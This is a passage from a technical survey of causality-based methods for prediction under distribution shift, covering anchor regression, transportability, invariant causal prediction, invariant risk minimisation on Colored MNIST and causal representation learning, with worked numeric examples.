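| 1 (training) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
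| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 3.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 10.50 | 1 | 0.10 |

As a falls, the causal predictor does better only once a is below about 0.38. The blood reading can lose more than half of its response to the illness and still be worth using in the old way. (If a rises instead, the causal predictor wins above about 2.62.)

The last column shows that the reading is exactly as informative at a = −1 as it was in training, even though its meaning has changed. There, (X₁ − X₂)/2 would have an error of 0.5. Prediction suffers because the old coefficient is still applied to the reading. A causal predictor avoids this problem by ignoring the reading, but it also loses the information the reading carries.

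Whether the causal predictor does better on average depends on how much a varies. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) analyses a model of the same form, in which each environment's coefficient is random. If the coefficients centre on zero, ordinary regression on the pooled data always does worse on average than a predictor that ignores the unstable input. If they centre on another value, it does worse only if they vary enough. In the blood test, letting a vary around 1 with variance s² adds s²/2 to the expected error of the averaging predictor, so the causal predictor has the smaller expected error only if s² is above 1.

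### The minimax theorem

The general result is about the largest error that a predictor makes in any environment. Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, approaches causality from this angle. For linear models, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give the result as

b_causal = argmin_b max_F E_F[(Y − Xᵀb)²]

Here b is a list of weights on the inputs, and F ranges over the distributions that result from interventions of any strength on any of the inputs. The causal weights are "minimax" because their largest error across these distributions is as small as any b can achieve.

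Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a version that makes the assumptions explicit:

- There is a set of inputs S for which P(y | x_S) is the same in every training environment. The direct causes of Y form such a set if they are all among the inputs and no environment changes the mechanism for Y.
- P(y | x_S) is also the same in the new environment. Training data cannot test this, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove anything useful about an unseen environment without an assumption of this kind.
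- Y is a linear function of the inputs in S plus independent noise, and the noise has the same distribution everywhere. They also prove a version without linearity.
- The measure of success is the worst mean squared error over every distribution that keeps P(y | x_S) as it was. Anything may happen to the other inputs.

The blood test shows why the theorem holds. At a = 0 the reading is pure noise, and a predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ has an error of

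(1 − b₁)² + 1 + b₂²

This is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. Every other predictor therefore has a worst-case error above 1, while the causal predictor has an error of 1 for every a. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) makes the same kind of argument in general form by constructing, for any environment, another in which a rival predictor does at least as badly as the stable predictor did in the original.

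*Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) proves for linear models that if the inputs can shift without limit, every set of weights except the causal one has an infinite worst-case error. In the blood test, any nonzero weight on X₂ makes the error grow without limit as *a* moves away from its training value.

The theorem gives the causal predictor no advantage when changes are mild. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that a will stay between 0.5 and 1.5. The minimax predictor for that range is 0.8X₁ + 0.4X₂. Its error is 0.56 at a = 1 and at most 0.8 elsewhere in the range, so it beats the causal predictor throughout that range. Rothenhäusler and colleagues criticize causal predictors in general for the same reason. They point out that changes in practice are seldom arbitrarily large, and that protecting against such changes reduces accuracy on ordinary data.

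However, a guarantee about the range can be wrong. If a turns out to be −1, the error of 0.8X₁ + 0.4X₂ is 2.48. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves more generally that minimax solutions that differ from the causal function need not stay robust when the interventions that occur are not the ones expected. Using only causes gives up some accuracy in exchange for protection against large changes. The value of that protection depends on how likely the changes are and how well one can predict their size.

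### Shifts in a hidden cause

Even unlimited shifts don't favour the causal predictor if they act on the wrong variable. In a model from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a hidden variable H affects both the input and the target:

X := A + H + noise
Y := X + 2H + noise

A is +1 or −1, depending on the batch the data came from, and H and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal weight on X is 1. Ordinary least squares gives a weight of about 1.67, because H tends to be high when X is high, and H also raises Y.

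If something outside the system shifts X, the causal predictor still misses Y by 2H plus noise, so its error stays at 5 for a shift of any size, even though P(y | x) changes. But if H shifts by t, the causal predictor's error is 5 + 4t², while the error of least squares is about 3.67 + 1.78t². Least squares is better for every t because its larger weight on X partly makes up for the change in H. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same pattern in a similar example, where the true causal weight did worse than three alternatives at every size of shift.

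Hidden causes are common. If one hospital admits sicker patients than another, the two may also differ in many ways that nobody has recorded, and some of these will affect the target directly. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* shows that even with such hidden causes, the causal function is a minimax solution if the interventions remove the confounding, or if, in a linear model, they make the inputs vary without limit in every direction. In other cases a different function may do better, but the paper shows that the strength of the confounding limits how far that function can be from the causal one.

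### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues' anchor regression lets the engineer choose a compromise between least squares, which protects against too little change in distribution, and the causal predictor, which often protects against more than necessary. It needs an "anchor", an observed variable A that varies in training and that no other variable in the system influences, such as the laboratory or year of data collection.

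Write r = Y − Xᵀb for the prediction error. Anchor regression splits r into a part that A predicts and a remainder, and chooses b to minimise

E[(r − E[r | A])²] + γ E[(E[r | A])²]

With γ = 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. A larger γ gives more weight to errors that differ systematically between laboratories. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches two-stage least squares, an older technique that recovers causal weights when the anchor affects Y only through the inputs.

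Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this penalised error, computed from training data, equals the largest error over a set of shifts in new data. These shifts move the variables in the same directions as the anchor did during training, up to about √γ times as far.

To apply this to the blood test, keep a at 1 but let two laboratories calibrate their machines differently, so that one adds 1 to every reading and the other subtracts 1:

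X₂ := Y + A + N₃, with A = +1 or −1

The part of the error that A predicts is −b₂A. Anchor regression then gives X₂ a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and X₁ the rest. The table shows the errors in a new laboratory whose readings are off by a fixed amount.

| Offset of the new laboratory | γ = 0 | γ = 1 (least squares) | γ = 4 | Causal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
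| 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 1 |

With γ = 4, the predictor has the smallest possible worst-case error for offsets up to 2, twice the offset in training. It keeps some weight on the blood reading and beats the causal predictor until the offset exceeds about 3.2.

Choosing γ requires judging how large future changes will be. Bühlmann suggests leaving out one training environment at a time and checking the worst error across the left-out environments. If the variables are jointly normal and the anchor is a single variable, γ also corresponds to a quantile of the error. Setting γ to 3.84, the square of 1.96, minimises the 95th percentile of the error across anchor values, because a normal variable stays within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time.

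The anchor may also influence Y or hidden causes directly. The method then cannot recover the causal weights, but its guarantee still covers further shifts of the same kind, including shifts in Y and the hidden causes. Bühlmann calls the result a "diluted form of causality". The guarantee doesn't cover changes the anchor never produced. For example, data from two laboratories that differ only in calibration provide no information about a test kit that changes a.

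An L2 penalty, which spreads weight evenly over interchangeable pixels, has a similar justification for a different kind of shift. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that if new data contain extra measurement noise, independent for each input and of variance at most γ, the worst-case error is the training error plus γ times the sum of the squared weights, which is what ridge regression minimises. The penalty can therefore be optimal when cameras add noise to the pixels but still offer no protection when cows are photographed on beaches.

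These results mostly concern linear models, and image classifiers are far from linear. Existing methods inspired by causality guarantee robustness to shifts of limited size only in linear settings, according to Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), who try to overcome this restriction in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*.

### When the label causes the pixels

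The blood test provides both a cause and an effect of the illness. A photograph of a cow seems to provide only effects, because the animal produces the pattern of light and not the other way around. On this view, the image contains none of the label's direct causes, so a strictly causal predictor would ignore it and guess from the base rates. The advice to use only causes therefore doesn't help with photographs unless we reinterpret it.

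Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, argue that most machine-learning tasks run in this direction. With handwritten digits, the cause is the writer's intention to write a seven, say, and the image is the effect. By the principle of independent causal mechanisms, P(image | label) can stay the same when the frequencies of the labels change. The classifier, however, needs the reverse:

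P(label | image) = P(image | label) P(label) / P(image)

This depends on the label frequencies as well as on the mechanism, just as the probability that someone with a cough had the infection depended on how common the infection was. If ones become more common, an ambiguous stroke is more likely to be a one, even though people's handwriting hasn't changed.

The problem is much smaller for clear images. If 4% of sevens but only 0.001% of ones have a certain shape, that shape is a seven with a probability of about 99.9%, even when ones are four times as common as sevens. Label frequencies alone are therefore unlikely to explain why a network fails on a plainly visible cow. A change in how the image is produced is more dangerous. An intervention on the inputs did not harm the causal predictor, but here it changes the mechanism that the classifier has to invert, as a new value of a does in the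 blood test.

Kilbertus and colleagues add that inverting a simple mechanism can be hard. Multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but no one knows a fast way to recover large primes from their product. Some inverses are also unstable, so a tiny change in the effect leads to a very different inferred cause, a problem they connect to adversarial examples. They propose searching for the cause instead. To classify a picture of a cat, a program could render images of many objects from many angles until one reproduces the picture, then return the name of that object. They prove that such a search finds a valid cause if one exists, provided the forward mechanism is known and deterministic and there are finitely many possible causes.

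For photographs, this mostly shifts the difficulty to building or learning the renderer and making the search fast enough. Kilbertus and colleagues also accept that ordinary classifiers often work well, partly because inferring a coarse property of the cause, such as the digit, is easier than recovering the cause in full.

### Does the label cause the image, or the image the label?

One can also argue the opposite, that the image causes the label. The label in a training set is usually a word that someone chose after looking at the picture. If an editor replaced the cow in the photograph with a camel, an annotator would write "camel", but the animal in the field would still be a cow. The usual test of causation is to intervene on a variable and see what else changes. By that test, the animal causes the pixels, which cause the annotation.

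The dispute is therefore partly about which variable Y stands for. When a system detects disease in a scan, Y is the patient's condition, which caused what the scan shows. When a system predicts which posts moderators will remove, Y is their response to the post. In many image datasets, Y could be either the object in the image or the annotator's label for it, because the two usually match.

If Y is the annotation, the invariance result applies to the whole image. As long as the annotators see only the image and apply the same standards, P(label | image) will be the same in every country. But this gives a learner little help in choosing features, because every pixel is now a potential cause of the label, including those that show grass. The annotator's rule ignores the grass and is stable, but the learner can still learn the wrong rule if every training cow stands on grass. The linear version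 of the minimax theorem avoids this problem by assuming that a linear relation seen on one range of inputs also holds outside it.

### The right invariance depends on the graph

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, work out what should stay the same under different causal diagrams. They begin with a system that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied between clinics, and possible reasons included the lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops.

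In this framework, spurious factors such as lighting affect the image but not the disease. They correlate with the disease because of a hidden common cause, whose distribution varies between environments. For example, staff might leave the light on more often for patients who see poorly, and more often in some clinics than in others. The stable part of the image, such as a damaged blood vessel, is whatever would look the same if someone changed the spurious factors.

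Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal diagram fit this description. Each family keeps a different distribution constant:

| Causal structure | Example | What stays the same across environments |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the stable features | Eye disease and a photograph of the retina | P(stable features ∣ label) |
| The stable features cause the label, which shares a hidden cause with the spurious factors | The text of a product review and whether readers find it helpful | P(stable features) |
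| The stable features are the causes of the label, and other inputs are its effects | A disease and a large set of medical tests | P(label ∣ stable features) |

In the review example, the text includes signs of how upbeat the writer is. People who read and write about books may be more upbeat than those who discuss electronics, and upbeat readers call more reviews helpful. The probability that readers find a given text helpful can therefore change between product types, even though the text is a cause of their judgement.

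The advice to look for causes and keep P(label | features) constant fits only the medical tests, and applying it to the retina could do harm. Suppose a damaged vessel appears in 90% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it, and 10% of patients have the disease in one clinic and 40% in another. A patient with a damaged vessel then has about a 67% chance of having the disease in the first clinic and 92% in the second. Damaged vessels also appear in 13.5% of all photographs in the first clinic and 39% in the second. A method that kept only features with a constant P(label | feature), or only features with a constant frequency, would therefore reject damaged vessels, the one sign that doctors want it to use.

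So "find what is invariant" is incomplete advice unless it specifies which distribution should be invariant. Wang and Veitch also find that even with the correct choice, a predictor isn't always robust, because for some causal structures learning the stable part doesn't guarantee accuracy in a new environment.

### Transportability

The minimax theorem assumes that the inputs outside the invariant set might change in any way. People often know more about what has changed. For example, a hospital that buys a new blood-test kit knows that the test has changed but that the toxin acts on the body as before. The theory of transportability describes what one can compute about a new environment from such knowledge and data from old environments.

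The usual tool is a selection diagram, which *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) describes as an ordinary causal diagram with extra arrows pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between environments. A variable without such an arrow keeps its equation and noise distribution across environments. A quantity is transportable if the diagram and the old data determine its value in the new environment.

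Suppose the diagram for the original blood test allows only X₁ to change, because patients in the new region have had more exposure to the toxin. Then P(y | x₁, x₂) stays the same, and the average (X₁ + X₂)/2 still has an error of 0.5. The causal predictor would therefore discard the reading without becoming more robust. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this point. When interventions affect only some of the inputs, under certain conditions there is a largest set of inputs whose prediction carries over.

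Suppose instead that the diagram allows a change in X₂. The old data contain no information about the new a, so the error of the average is not transportable. But if the hospital has recorded X₁ and X₂ for some new patients, it can estimate a without knowing how ill any of them are, because the covariance between X₁ and X₂ equals a as long as X₁ still has variance 1. If the estimate is −1, the hospital can switch to (X₁ − X₂)/2 and bring the error back to 0.5. This calculation relies on the linear equations as well as the diagram, but it shows how much knowing which mechanism changed can improve on the minimax predictor.

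If there are no new patients yet, the hospital may still be able to bound the error. If it knows only that a lies between −1 and 1, the error of the average will be between 0.5 and 3.5. Jalaldoust and colleagues call finding such bounds in general partial transportability. They consider every causal model that fits both the old data and the diagram, and look for the one in which a given predictor does worst. More data from the old environments would not remove the uncertainty, because the models that disagree about the new environment all fit the old data perfectly.

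One of their examples has two training environments and a target in which a predictor based on an effect beats the causal one. Ten binary causes determine Y, except that a hidden factor flips it 20% of the time. An input W records the hidden factor almost perfectly in training but is random in the target environment. Another input, Z, copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. Jalaldoust and colleagues report these error rates:

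| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Target environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z alone | 3% | 5% | 4% |

As expected, the predictor that does best in training fails in the target environment. The causal predictor is stable, but its error is five times that of a predictor that uses only Z, an effect of Y. This doesn't contradict the minimax theorem, because the theorem allows the mechanism for Z to change, and the diagram here rules that out. Z must therefore equal Y at least 90% of the time, so the error of the predictor that uses only Z can't exceed 10%, whatever happens to the causes or to W.

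Jalaldoust and colleagues also give a procedure that uses such bounds to search for the predictor with the smallest worst-case error. The bounds' reliability depends on the diagram. If the diagram omits an arrow to Z and Z's mechanism does change, the true error can be far above 10%, and the old data may show no sign of this.

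## Can a learner find causal features without being told them?

Transportability needs a causal diagram, and for most data nobody has one. A learner could instead compare environments and keep the relations that stay stable. This can work with a few named variables, though the results are often very conservative. With photographs, the learner also has to construct the variables, which is much harder.

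### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn the stability of causal mechanisms into a search procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). It needs data from at least two environments, none of which changes the equation for the target Y. It has two steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether a single regression fits all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
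2. Return only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

In the blood test, exposure X₁ causes the illness Y, which raises the reading X₂. Suppose a second hospital has patients whose exposure varies more (a variance of 4 instead of 1), or a kit that responds twice as strongly to the illness, or both. With unlimited data, the tests give the following results.

| Subset | Exposure and kit differ | Only exposure differs | Only the kit differs |
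|---|---|---|---|
| No inputs | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| X₁ | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| X₂ | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| X₁ and X₂ | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| ICP returns | X₁ | X₁ | Nothing |

If the hospitals differ only in their equipment, the illness has the same distribution in both, so a rule that uses no inputs is stable too. The empty set therefore passes, and it shares no features with any other set.

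If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, ICP returns a variable that is not a direct cause at most 5% of the time. This is because the full set of direct causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and when it does, the overlap of the passing subsets contains only direct causes. ICP does not require knowledge of which variables differ between the environments. Hidden common causes of Y and its inputs can make the basic version fail, although Peters and colleagues extend it to some of these cases.

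ICP can miss causal features despite its guarantee against false inclusions. With only one environment, it returns no features. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) gives an example in which the sets {1, 2} and {3} both pass the invariance test but have no overlap, so ICP again returns nothing. The paper also notes that the set ICP returns need not be invariant itself. A predictor built from that set could therefore lack the stability that motivated the search.

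Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds every direct cause in a linear model with normal noise if, for example, each input has an environment that intervenes on it alone. In some diagrams, one intervention on a well-placed cause is enough. In 100 simulated scenarios, ICP kept its rate of false selections at or below the intended 5%, while each alternative method reached 40% or more in some scenario. This control reduced ICP's power to detect true causes. It was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 scenarios, while a method that exploits non-normal noise was best in 54.

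Another test of ICP used yeast expression levels for 6,170 genes, measured in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. ICP predicted eight effects that held-out deletion experiments could check, very few for thousands of genes, but six were right. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and no rival method got more than two of its top eight right. The success rate depends on the settings, since one version of ICP got 9 of 21 right with a looser requirement for how well a model must fit.

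The results were similarly conservative in a study of 4,739 American pupils. Peters and colleagues split the pupils into two environments by distance from a four-year college, and looked for causes of earning a bachelor's degree among 13 attributes. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two attributes had an effect clearly different from zero in all 1,565: the pupil's test score and whether the father had a college degree.

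The number of subsets doubles with each new input, so 30 inputs already give more than a billion. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) tries to reduce the number of tests by finding one large invariant set and then pruning it. However, *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether any useful invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even for linear models and two environments. No method can therefore be fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The proof translates a class of logic problems already known to be hard into this one. The problem remains hard even when the data determine a unique answer.

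By contrast, an L1 penalty can often remove irrelevant inputs with little computation. Gu and colleagues propose a penalty for spurious inputs that grows with how much an input makes predictions differ between environments. It finds the causal solution efficiently only under extra assumptions about how the variables relate. A weaker penalty gives a compromise between the causal solution and the most accurate one, much as anchor regression does.

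### Visual causes

ICP can't start from raw pixels. A 784-pixel digit has about 10²³⁶ subsets of pixels, and none would be the right one, because the same stroke can appear in different places. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) defines the visual cause of a behaviour T, such as a person saying "seven" after seeing an image, as a function of the whole image. Pixels make up a feature such as a horizontal bar rather than cause it.

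Their main example has two hidden coins. If the first lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar, and the coin also affects T directly. If the second lands heads, the image contains a horizontal bar, and the bar itself affects T. Both bars therefore predict T, but only the horizontal one causes it. The test is to edit the image and leave the coins alone:

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ_h P(T | i, h) P(h)

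Here man(I = i) means that someone has changed the image to i, and h stands for the hidden causes that affect T directly. The table uses made-up probabilities.

| Bars in the image | Chance of T if the image arose naturally | Chance of T if someone edited the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% |
| Vertical only | 40% | 25% |
| Horizontal only | 60% | 75% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

When someone erases both bars, the first coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so the chance of T is the average of 10% and 40%. The visual cause is the function that sorts images by the last column, which in this case is the same as sorting them by whether they contain a horizontal bar.

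Testing every image would take too many experiments. Chalupka and colleagues prove that images with the same natural chance of T almost always have the same chance after editing. A learner can therefore group images by ordinary prediction and run one experiment per group, or four in this case. The exceptions are exact coincidences. For example, if a vertical bar alone and a horizontal bar alone both gave T a 50% natural chance, the learner would group them together even though their chances differ after editing. With limited data, the learner could make the same mistake when two chances are merely close.

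They then trained a small network on such images and had it make the smallest edits that it predicted would change T. A simulation supplied the true effect of each edit, and the network learned from the results. At first almost 40% of the edits failed, and after 20 rounds about 6% did. The network had learned to change the horizontal bar and ignore the vertical one. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, people recruited online judged the edited images.

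The framework assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and that the image does not depict it. These assumptions hold for an annotator's label but not for a disease that shows up in a scan. The learner also needs to experiment, for example by making a picture of a cow on sand and asking an annotator to label it.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues try to do without experiments by comparing environments, as ICP does, but they let a network construct the features. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w on top of it:

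minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
where w also minimises R_e(v ∘ Φ) over all classifiers v, in every environment e

R_e is the average error in environment e. The problem has two levels because checking any Φ requires finding the best classifier for it in each environment separately. A single w can be best in every country if Φ keeps the shape of the animal, but not if Φ keeps only the colour of the ground, whose link to the label differs between countries. Unlike ICP, IRM lets the amount of noise in Y differ between environments.

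Solving the two-level problem directly is impractical for a network. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the score itself and fixes w at the number 1:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ

The slope measures whether multiplying every score by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, the scores are not optimal for that environment, and the penalty, weighted by λ, increases.

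Suppose that the label, a shape cue and a colour cue are each +1 or −1. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. With squared error, the best colour-only rule for the pooled data outputs 0.7 times the colour value. The best multiplier would be 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so the slopes are 0.14 and −0.14. The colour rule has a total error of 1.02, against 1.50 for the best shape-only rule, whose slopes are zero. Ordinary training therefore selects colour, and λ has to exceed about 12 before the shape rule beats this colour rule.

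### Colored MNIST

Those percentages come from Colored MNIST, a benchmark that Arjovsky and colleagues made from handwritten digits. They gave digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then coloured each digit red or green to match its label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The label noise is needed to make shape the weaker cue in training. A rule that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

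| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM recovered most of the accuracy that ERM had lost, even though nobody had specified that colour was the problem. Converting the images to greyscale worked even better, but it requires knowing in advance which feature to remove.

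The success depended heavily on the settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), these came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,257 that took effect after 190 training steps. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) found that the original version worked only if the penalty jumped at roughly 200 to 300 steps. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals during training, made it more dependable. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), which used a different set of coloured digits, IRM did no better than ERM, while training on greyscale images worked perfectly.

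The two training environments of Colored MNIST are also unusually similar. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) argues that this similarity is why IRM works there. When environments differ more, a network can reduce the penalty by learning features that reveal which environment a picture came from. IRM's accuracy gradually fell as the training data moved towards a harder variant based on this idea.

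Another weakness lies in the approximation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that IRMv1 can miss simple invariances that the full two-level problem would capture. The ±1 example makes this concrete if we lower the label noise to 10%, so that shape matches the label 90% of the time. The score

0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour

then has a slope of exactly zero however often colour matches the label, so it incurs no penalty at all. Its squared error in the two training environments is 0.30 and 0.24, below the 0.36 of the best shape-only rule, and IRMv1 therefore prefers it. If colour matches the label only 10% of the time, its error rises to 0.76. The sign of the score still follows the shape, so in this small example the damage is to the scores and not to the predicted classes. With the 25% noise of Colored MNIST, no mixture of shape and colour passes in this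 way, so the standard test could not have exposed this flaw in the example.

### How many environments does IRM need?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies IRM in a model with hidden invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and hidden environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. When the image is a linear mixture of these features, IRM's best solution is the invariant predictor only if there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, the best solution relies on environmental features, which lowers its training error.

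To see why, suppose the two background features are the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky. Each has variance 1 and a mean with the same sign as the label. The sizes of the means are 2 and 1 in one country, and 1 and 2 in another. The sum of the features is stable even though the features themselves aren't. Divided by √2, the sum has a mean of size 2.12 and a variance of 1 in both countries, so it predicts the label with about 98% accuracy in each. If the animal's shape has a mean of size 1 and the same variance, it predicts the label with only 84% accuracy. But in a new country where the background means have sizes 2 and 1 and the opposite sign to the label, the sum is right only about 2% of the time.

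If a third training country had means of 1 and 0, neither the sum nor any other combination of the two backgrounds would be equally predictive in all three countries. Colored MNIST fits the same pattern, with one obvious environmental feature and two training environments. A photograph may have thousands of environmental features, but few datasets come from thousands of environments. The sufficient condition that Arjovsky and colleagues had proved also requires more environments as the problem grows, but they hoped that two would often be enough in practice.

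For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because almost no training examples fall in the region where it behaves like ERM. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, it relies on the environmental features for nearly every image, and if their relation to the label has reversed, it is almost always wrong. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training will find it. Still, a low penalty in training is no evidence that a predictor will be safe in a very different environment.

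Most repairs change the penalty or the way the network trains. One alternative penalises differences between environments in average error, and *Fishr* penalises differences in gradient variance. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* adds a term that matches the distribution of features within each class. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) shows that in a toy problem with two cues, the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one often goes uphill, so a network that starts from the wrong features can get stuck. Its remedy is to build a varied set of features before applying the penalty.

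These changes can help a learner use the environments it has, but they can't replace missing ones. No penalty that compares only the first two countries in the example above can distinguish the sum of the background features from a causal feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to several of the alternatives.

### Recovering hidden variables

Causal representation learning has a larger goal than finding one stable predictor. It assumes that hidden causal variables z, such as an object's size and the lighting, produce the image x through an unknown function, and it tries to recover z and sometimes the arrows between its parts. Exact recovery is too much to ask, since no image can reveal whether size is in metres or feet. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition of success, in which each learned variable is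 a reversible function of one true variable:

z_j(learned) = ψ_j(z_π(j)(true))

The function ψ_j allows for a change of units, and π for a change of order. Under a weaker definition, the learner recovers variables only in blocks, such as everything about the lighting as one group.

A single unlabelled dataset is not enough for this in general. Suppose that size s and brightness b are independent and normal with variance 1. Then

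u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

are also independent and normal with variance 1. A program that draws pictures from u and v can produce exactly the same pictures, equally often, as one that draws them from s and b. Nothing in the pictures favours one pair over the other. If the drawing function can be any smooth function, other distributions don't solve the problem, because one can reshape each variable to be normal, mix the two, and reshape them back.

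A second dataset can distinguish the two descriptions. If more variable lighting raises the variance of b to 4, s is unchanged, but u and v both rise to a variance of 2.5 and acquire a correlation of −0.6. A learner that assumes the change affected only one mechanism will choose s and b. If the variances of s and b had both risen to 4, the two descriptions would again fit equally well, so the environments have to change the variables in different ways.

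Pairs of images can also provide this information. When someone photographs an object, changes a lamp and photographs it again, b changes and s does not, but u and v both change. The learner can therefore look for the description in which the fewest variables change, which relies on a sparsity assumption. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews results of this kind, including proofs for pairs taken before and after an unknown intervention and for time series in which the learner knows which variables someone changed. Other proofs need no pairs but assume a separate intervention on each hidden variable, or a restricted relation between the variables and the image.

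Sparsity can also apply to the links between hidden variables and observed data. One set of conditions in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) requires each hidden cause to have at least two observed items that depend on it alone. This is plausible for a long questionnaire, where some questions may measure only one trait, but less so for a photograph, where a pixel's brightness usually depends on the object, its position and the light.

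Until recently, most of this theory assumed unlimited data. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove guarantees for finite samples. They recover the hidden variables, the arrows between them and the intervention targets, and the number of environments they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Each intervention may affect several unknown variables, and nobody has to design the targets in advance. So few environments may be enough because variables can differ in which environments affect them. Ten environments allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such patterns, so each of 1,000 variables could have its own.

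The result assumes that the observations are a linear mixture of the hidden variables. Pixels are not, since moving a cow ten pixels to the left doesn't add a fixed pattern to the picture. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) doesn't assume a particular form for the mixture, but it concentrates on what is identifiable and does not analyse how many samples a learner would need. For photographs, then, a gap remains between what a learner could recover in principle and what it can recover from a realistic collection.

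Learned features can make sense to people without being causal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that researchers can often name. A feature with a clear name may be only one of several descriptions that fit the same activity, and telling those descriptions apart typically takes data from multiple interventions on the underlying variables.

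### Causal image classifiers

Some researchers build a causal diagram into the classifier and skip the search for hidden variables. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, argue that the association between images and labels changes between environments because of confounding, while the causal effect of the image on the label does not. They estimate this effect with a learned representation r of the image x:

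P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r | x) Σ_x′ P(y | r, x′) P(x′)

The inner sum combines the representation of one image with many other images x′, so that a cow's usual background no longer favours the label "cow". Mao and colleagues reported that this method was more accurate than standard classifiers on shifted test sets.

The formula is valid only if r carries the whole effect of the image and has no further confounding with the label. In addition, if r is a fixed function of the image, the data never pair one image's representation with a different image. The network has to extrapolate to such pairs, and the diagram doesn't guarantee that it will do so correctly. The reported gains may therefore come partly from mixing images in training, which can act as augmentation, rather than from the causal estimate.

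*Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Causality* (2021) applies a similar idea to adversarial examples. It attributes networks' vulnerability to spurious correlations and trains networks to treat normal and attacked images alike with respect to those correlations. This explanation fits the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, but it can't be complete, since Moayeri and colleagues found that networks trained to resist attacks can rely more on backgrounds. Chalupka and colleagues had already suggested that their edited digits could make a classifier more robust. An edit that fools the network but not a person becomes a training example with the person's label, so the method resembles adversarial training in which a person checks every label.

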